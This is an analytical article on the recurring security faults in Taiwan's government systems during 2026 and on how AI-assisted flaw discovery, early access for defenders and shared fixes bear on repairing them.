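Taiwan's government keeps finding the same faults in its own tests. When its annual attack exercises began in April 2026, most of the weaknesses were insecure settings such as preset passwords, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (April 2026)* (2026). MODA's *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (May 2026)* (2026) describes another exercise, in which testers reached the management pages of some government websites without logging in, by changing the web address, because the agencies had relied on nobody knowing the address.

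Auditors find similar problems. In 2026, the ministry's Administration for Cyber Security completed 60 audits of government bodies and other organizations under the cybersecurity law. *完成115年60場資安稽核 資安署公布六大常見缺失籲機關強化防護* (謝, 2026) lists the common failings, which included late repairs of high-risk flaws, equipment that its maker no longer supported, weak control of suppliers and poor separation between networks. The published list doesn't show how many of the 60 had each failing.

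Old systems stay in use because replacing them is sure to cause disruption now, while a break-in is only a possibility. An agency has to move the data, retrain its staff and keep the service running. Age is often only part of the problem. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) bulletin for December 2025 describes hackers who used a flaw in an agency's remote-access system to log in, create an account and plant malicious software on a database server. Investigators found outdated firewall software, an expired license for intrusion prevention and a management page that accepted connections from anywhere.

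Suppliers add to the difficulty because they build and run many government systems. In the April report, a contractor's new employee installed an infected software package on a personal laptop while working at an agency. The agency could control what that laptop connected to but had much less control over what the employee installed on it.

Taiwan has found a sensible way to reduce the work of checking suppliers. Under a plan that began in May, 121 agencies authorized joint audits of 15 major technology suppliers, according to MODA's *第27次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of an August managers' meeting. With about eight agencies per supplier, agencies working separately would have asked each company much the same questions eight times or more. Auditors had visited nine of the 15 by the end of July.

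Tight budgets are a plausible cause too, but the evidence is thin. Hsu and Saunders, in *Resilience Is Deterrence*, write that Taiwan raised its defense budget to 3% of GDP in 2025 but put relatively little of the money into digital resilience. They recommend at least $300 million a year, though Saunders runs a security company and may have an interest in higher spending. A shortfall in defense spending also doesn't explain why a civilian agency left open a test interface that may take an hour to remove once somebody knows it exists.

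Divided responsibility better explains why those faults, which were cheap to fix, remained. An agency's public relations office might set up an event registration page and then forget about it. The IT staff can see the page but don't know whether anyone still needs it, so it stays online. In July, the portal, the sign-on service and the internal systems may well have had different owners, each of whom could have assumed that another was checking identities properly.

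Ownership is also unclear for devices that few people think of as computers. In several incidents in May 2026, hackers took over surveillance cameras and door-card readers, most of which had no firewall and received no regular updates. If a building manager buys the cameras, the IT department may never add them to its list of devices.

### What Taiwan's government told organizations to do

On August 13, the ministry said that the government had guidelines for AI-related threats, but Focus Taiwan didn't name them in its report. The most likely candidate is the ministry's April advice. Another is a set of cabinet guidelines on AI for critical infrastructure, described in *AI巨頭警告：先修對外系統漏洞* (林, 2026). The cabinet guidelines cover attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems and mistakes in designing AI systems.

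| Date in 2026 | Audience | Main measures | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Agencies and companies | Second login check, minimal permissions, offline backups, no open test interfaces | None stated |
| August 31 | All agencies | Shut idle systems, move test and backup systems inside, isolate or replace old equipment | One month |
| October 21 | Companies | Fewer public entry points, separate administrator accounts, isolated backups | None stated |
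| December 3 | Mainly companies | List public services, repair the riskiest first, check permissions on every interface | None stated |

The April advice also recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the employee's device. A passkey can't be derived from an employee number. The ministry wants agency heads to personally supervise the handling of software flaws and to use average repair time as a main measure of performance.

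The ministry also urged agencies to shift resources from preventing attacks toward detection, response and recovery. That suits ransomware, where a good backup restores the service, but it suits the July attack less well because backups can't undo the theft of personnel records.

The August order is firmer because it has a deadline, but it has gaps. None of its three instructions concerns passwords or the sign-on bridge, so an agency could comply fully and still let in an attacker who guesses a password. An agency that still needs old equipment can set a replacement date instead of isolating it, and the order doesn't limit how distant that date can be. According to the STUST copy of the order, agencies report the results to their own chief information security officer, which makes it hard for outsiders to check compliance. The audit findings published on December 1 can't establish whether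 agencies complied, because the auditors may have made some of their visits before the order.

The October advice, described by 林 (2026) in *資安署公布AI攻擊防護策略，企業資料庫與備份列重點*, is more specific about backups. It recommends keeping three copies on two kinds of storage, with at least one copy offline or impossible to alter, and practicing restoration every quarter. The backup system should have its own accounts and its own part of the network. These rules would also make a backup system much less useful to attackers trying to reach other systems.

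The December notice from the National Institute of Cyber Security lists remote-access systems, firewalls and mail servers as the first things to repair, according to 林 (2026), in *資安院示警AI加快網攻 企業先補哪些漏洞？*. The notice also dates the institute's discovery of attackers using AI to late July, which is hard to reconcile with the alerts the institute began issuing on July 20. The institute may mean a later wave of attacks that also reached companies.

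American officials have reached similar conclusions. CISA issued guidance on November 30, after attackers using AI agent tools had broken into several federal civilian agencies. It advised applying existing measures properly before buying new products, according to 商傳媒's *AI自主攻擊入侵美聯邦機構 CISA發布指引急防「機器速度」威脅* (2026). This advice deserves more weight than similar lists from vendors because it doesn't promote anyone's product, but agreement between governments doesn't show how well the measures work.

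### How AI finds and repairs a software flaw

Many of the July openings were local mistakes, but attackers also exploit flaws in software that thousands of organizations use. AI can help at every stage from finding such a flaw to removing it, though much more at some stages than others.

Suppose a programmer reserved space for a 64-character username but forgot to check the length. A model reading the code can detect the missing check and predict that a longer name will overwrite neighboring memory.

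The model then has to confirm that the weakness is real. It runs a copy of the program in an isolated environment and enters a 200-character name, which crashes the program. This confirmation saves the software maker a great deal of work, because its experts can reproduce the crash in minutes.

To repair the flaw, the model adds a length check and tries the long name again. It also runs the program's other tests to check that ordinary users can still log in. A person should review the change, because a bad patch can pass the test without removing the flaw. For example, a patch that rejected only names of exactly 200 characters would stop this crash, but a name of 201 characters would still crash the program.

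The maker then releases an update, and every customer has to install it. An agency's staff may need to test it with their own software, schedule a time to take the service down, and check afterward that the repair worked. AI can help plan and test the installation, but the service may still have to go offline for a while.

The best-known early test of the first three stages was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the August 2025 final, automated systems had to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source software. DARPA reported that the seven teams together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each system alone found fewer. The contest did not test installing the repairs.

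AI systems found flaws on a much larger scale in 2026. According to MODA's April report, new models found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The ministry also reports that the exploits worked in up to 72% of cases. A working exploit helps defenders confirm a flaw, but an attacker with the same model could use one to break in.

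The number of published flaws is also growing fast. In June, an international association of incident response teams raised its forecast for 2026 from 59,427 to about 66,000, partly because of discoveries made with AI, according to MODA's *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026). Even the higher forecast now looks too low. It averages 5,500 a month, but 商傳媒 reports 17,000 new flaws in October, up from 4,000 in October 2025.

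Finding these flaws can help defenders. Many had existed for years, and defenders can repair the ones they find before attackers do. Mosk's study of firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview supports this view, since disclosures rose but exploitation didn't.

### Early access for defenders

Early access gives defenders time to use a new model to find flaws before attackers can use it. The clearest example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave the firms in Mosk's study their access. Anthropic has since launched OSS Scanner, a tool that gives free AI scans to open-source projects that apply.

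The American government wants to extend the idea through a voluntary system, which an executive order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to design. According to MODA's May report, developers would give the government their most capable models 30 days before release, and selected partners would use them to protect critical infrastructure. The order also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches. The order rules out any licensing requirement for new models.

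A head start of 30 days may be too short. If a software maker takes 20 days to find, confirm and repair a flaw, and an agency takes another 14 to install the update, the agency finishes four days after the model's release. Faster work by the maker helps little if the agency is slow to install the update. The plan also depends on developers taking part, and attackers may already have a comparable model.

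商傳媒's *AI恐襲關鍵設施！逾百家科技巨頭警告政府速升級防禦* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, asked governments in an open letter on August 27 to let trusted organizations use advanced AI for defense. The signatories also asked for funding to protect hospitals, water systems and others that can't afford protection themselves. Several of them sell AI or security services and would benefit from such spending. The request still addresses a real problem, because a water company can make little use of a model if it has no one to run it.

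Taiwan benefits indirectly from the American programs whenever a large firm fixes software that Taiwanese agencies use, but it has to look after the software that its own contractors write. In July, the ministry opened its second bug hunt, in which hackers can use AI tools to test important software and security products that the government uses. Only five software makers had signed up by the end of the month. The national institute also plans a platform to find flaws automatically, according to *以AI對抗AI！資安院建構「快、廣、深」的國家資安防護體系* (謝, 2026).

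### One repair for everyone

The most hopeful argument about AI and cybersecurity is that defenders will win in the long run because they need to fix each flaw only once. An attacker who finds a flaw in an email program can use it against many victims, but a single patch from the maker can protect all of them. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create new ones, attackers will eventually have few left to use.

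The argument works best for unreleased software. A maker that uses AI to remove a flaw before release doesn't have to distribute an update, and attackers never see the faulty version. Makers also have access to the full source code and the people who wrote it, which outsiders often lack.

For software already in use, a patch protects only those who install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see which lines have changed. In the username example, the new length check would tell them exactly where to send a long name. AI makes that comparison easier, and every computer without the update remains vulnerable. The time at risk after an update's release is:

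time at risk = time to install − time attackers need to build an attack

Installing updates quickly is much more valuable when attackers are faster. An agency that installs updates after 14 days is never at risk from a published patch if attackers need 30 days to turn it into an attack, so cutting the installation time to three days would gain the agency nothing. If attackers need four hours, the agency is at risk for almost 14 days, and the same cut would remove 11 of them.

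MODA's April report cites an estimate from a tracker called the Zero Day Clock that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024. This median can include only the minority of flaws that attackers exploited. The fall also predates the strong models of 2026, so those models can't have caused it.

Many organizations take far longer than 14 days. In April 2026, CISA added eight flaws to its list of those that attackers were using. Five had catalog numbers from earlier years, including one in printing software from 2023. The growing number of new flaws will make such delays harder to avoid. An agency affected by 1% of the flaws published each month would have had 170 to repair in October, up from 40 a year earlier. An agency that can't repair them all should start with flaws that attackers already use on systems facing the internet, as the ministry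 recommends.

Agencies will also keep some equipment that its maker no longer patches. AI may find a flaw in an old router in minutes, but that helps the owner only if they can isolate or replace the router.

Taiwan's case shows a bigger limit to the argument. The July attackers apparently needed no zero-day. Even if software makers used AI to fix every flaw in their products, the predictable passwords, open test interfaces and password-only bridge would remain. Attackers who could no longer find software flaws would probably rely on weak settings even more.

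Software flaws and bad settings sometimes overlap. One warning in the April report concerns a Juniper network product whose default password let outsiders take full control. Juniper could fix that for all its customers with one update, but no manufacturer can do the same for a ministry that derives passwords from employee numbers.

Governments can still protect many systems with a single repair. If the operator of a national sign-on service requires a second proof of identity, it protects every system that accepts those logins, and no individual agency has to act. A supplier can correct a fault in a website template for all the agencies that use it. Because one mistake in a shared service exposes many systems, these services are the best places to start repairs.

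The faults that remain are local, and AI can help agencies search for them too. In May, the ministry said it would try using AI to examine critical systems. At the prices in the British tests of the Astra models, searching each of the 71 agencies in Taiwan's 2025 drills on the scale of the July attack would cost about $570,000 in total, not including repairs. The agencies would also have to repeat the search, because a contractor can open a new test interface the following week.
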